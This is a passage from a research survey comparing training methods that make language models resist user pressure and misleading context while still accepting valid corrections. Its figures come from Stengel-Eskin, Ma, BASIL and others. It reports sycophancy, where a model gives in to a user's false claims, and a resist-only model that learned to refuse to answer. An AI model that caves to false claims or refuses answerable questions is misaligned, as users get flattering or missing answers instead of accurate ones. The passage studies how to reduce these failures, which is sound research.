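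BayesDPO did better, lowering the user's total influence from 1.161 to 0.696 with one answer per question and from 0.505 to 0.344 with five. Both methods also brought the model's probabilities closer to its Bayesian answers when the prompt contained no opinion, so the model had not become less sensitive to evidence in general. These results come from one very small model, tested on the tasks it was trained on.

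### Rewarding the right change of mind

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on arguments between two other models. The two models first answered a trivia question separately, then debated it for up to four turns. At each turn the speaker wrote several alternative replies, and the researchers followed each of them to see where the debate went. They scored every reply by

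score = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that directly follow it

In one debate, a model wrongly suggested Paul McCartney. The reply "I disagree, it's definitely Shirley Bassey" scored well because it was right and led to more correct answers later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist and where it should give way. They also trained versions on only one kind of case. The table gives results on new trivia debates.

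| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
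| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only on resistance made all three models reject most valid corrections. Balanced training made them far better at keeping correct answers, and only Mistral-7B then accepted valid corrections less often than before.

Some of the gains carried over to new settings. Balanced training lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B adopted false answers from 60.8 to 22.7 percent when an adversary argued for them on questions from other datasets. Before training, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent when it was challenged with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" After balanced training, it stayed at about 73 percent. The model trained only to resist also held steady under this challenge, but its accuracy before the challenge averaged 43.9 percent because it had learned to refuse to answer in some training runs.

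The researchers also had the 70-billion-parameter model discuss common-sense questions with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Balanced training raised the pair's average accuracy from 73.2 to 78.5 percent when the larger model went first, but made little difference when the smaller one did.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked at what made the trained Llama-3.1-8B change its answer. Using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the rival one, they could predict with 96 percent accuracy whether it would switch. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to pick the answer it rated more plausible, which works for trivia because a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. It may work badly for recent news, because a true report of something that happened after training can look implausible to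 the model, as the year 2025 did to Gemini 3.

### Training on notes, testing on pressure

Ma and colleagues came closest to testing whether training a model to use documents makes it more sycophantic. Besides training four models to resist pressure, they trained the same models to correct their answers when given a reference note. This improved at least one measure of correction in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. They counted a trade-off in 7 of those 13, usually because the model also gave in more often to a user who offered no evidence.

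This side effect varied widely in size and direction. Llama-3.1-8B gave in 20.7 points more often on a set of questions about common misconceptions, but 26.4 points less often on PopQA. Training on both goals together improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations. Training against pressure did not always reduce how often a model gave in. Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave in before this training, did so more often on all four datasets afterwards.

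Unlike Ma's training, faithfulness training often rewards a model for replacing a correct answer with a false one from a document, so it could plausibly do more to make the model give in to users.

### Where the evidence is missing

The table lists the fixes from this section and the previous one. It includes pruning, which is not training, as a useful comparison. A dash means we found no published test, though one may exist.

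| Fix | Following a correct document | Learning flipped labels | Resisting a user's false claim | Resisting misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on swapped passages | Mixed: Longpre and colleagues; Neeman and colleagues | – | – | – |
| Training on correct notes | Improved in most cases: Ma and colleagues | – | Mixed: Ma and colleagues | – |
| MetaICL | – | – | – | Worsened: *When Context Misleads* |
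| Symbol tuning | – | Improved: the original symbol tuning paper | – | Worsened, sharply in two of four models: *When Context Misleads* |
| J-ICL | – | – | – | Improved in three of four models: *When Context Misleads* |
| Opinions that carry no information | – | – | Improved: Jerry Wei and colleagues | – |
| Consistency training | – | – | Improved: Irpan and colleagues | Improved: Chua and colleagues |
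| Training against pressure | Often worsened: Ma and colleagues | – | Improved in three of four models: Ma and colleagues | – |
| Mixed claims from users and documents | Worsened, for one-sentence claims: Li and colleagues | – | Improved: Li and colleagues | – |
| BayesSFT | – | – | Mixed: *BASIL* | – |
| BayesDPO | – | – | Improved: *BASIL* | – |
| Persuasion-balanced training | – | – | Improved: Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | – |
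| Pruning | Worsened, for one-sentence claims: Shapira and colleagues | – | Improved: Shapira and colleagues | – |

Many of the improvements are on the same kind of conflict that the training targeted. Irpan's models, for example, were trained on three sets of questions and tested on a fourth, but the user's remark was of the same kind in training and testing. The clearest case of training on one conflict helping with another is still Chua's consistency training, which improved how models handled mislabelled examples.

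The flipped-label column has only one entry because neither the arbitrary-label test of the pruned models nor ICLEval shows whether a model can reverse the meaning of a familiar word.

The most useful missing result is the effect of faithfulness training on sycophancy. Bi et al. and Si et al. have already trained suitable models. Researchers could take questions these models answer correctly, add a user's false claim but no document, and compare the answers with those from the same models before training. A second set, in which a model first answers wrongly and then receives a correct document, would show whether any change came from trusting users more or from revising answers more readily in general.
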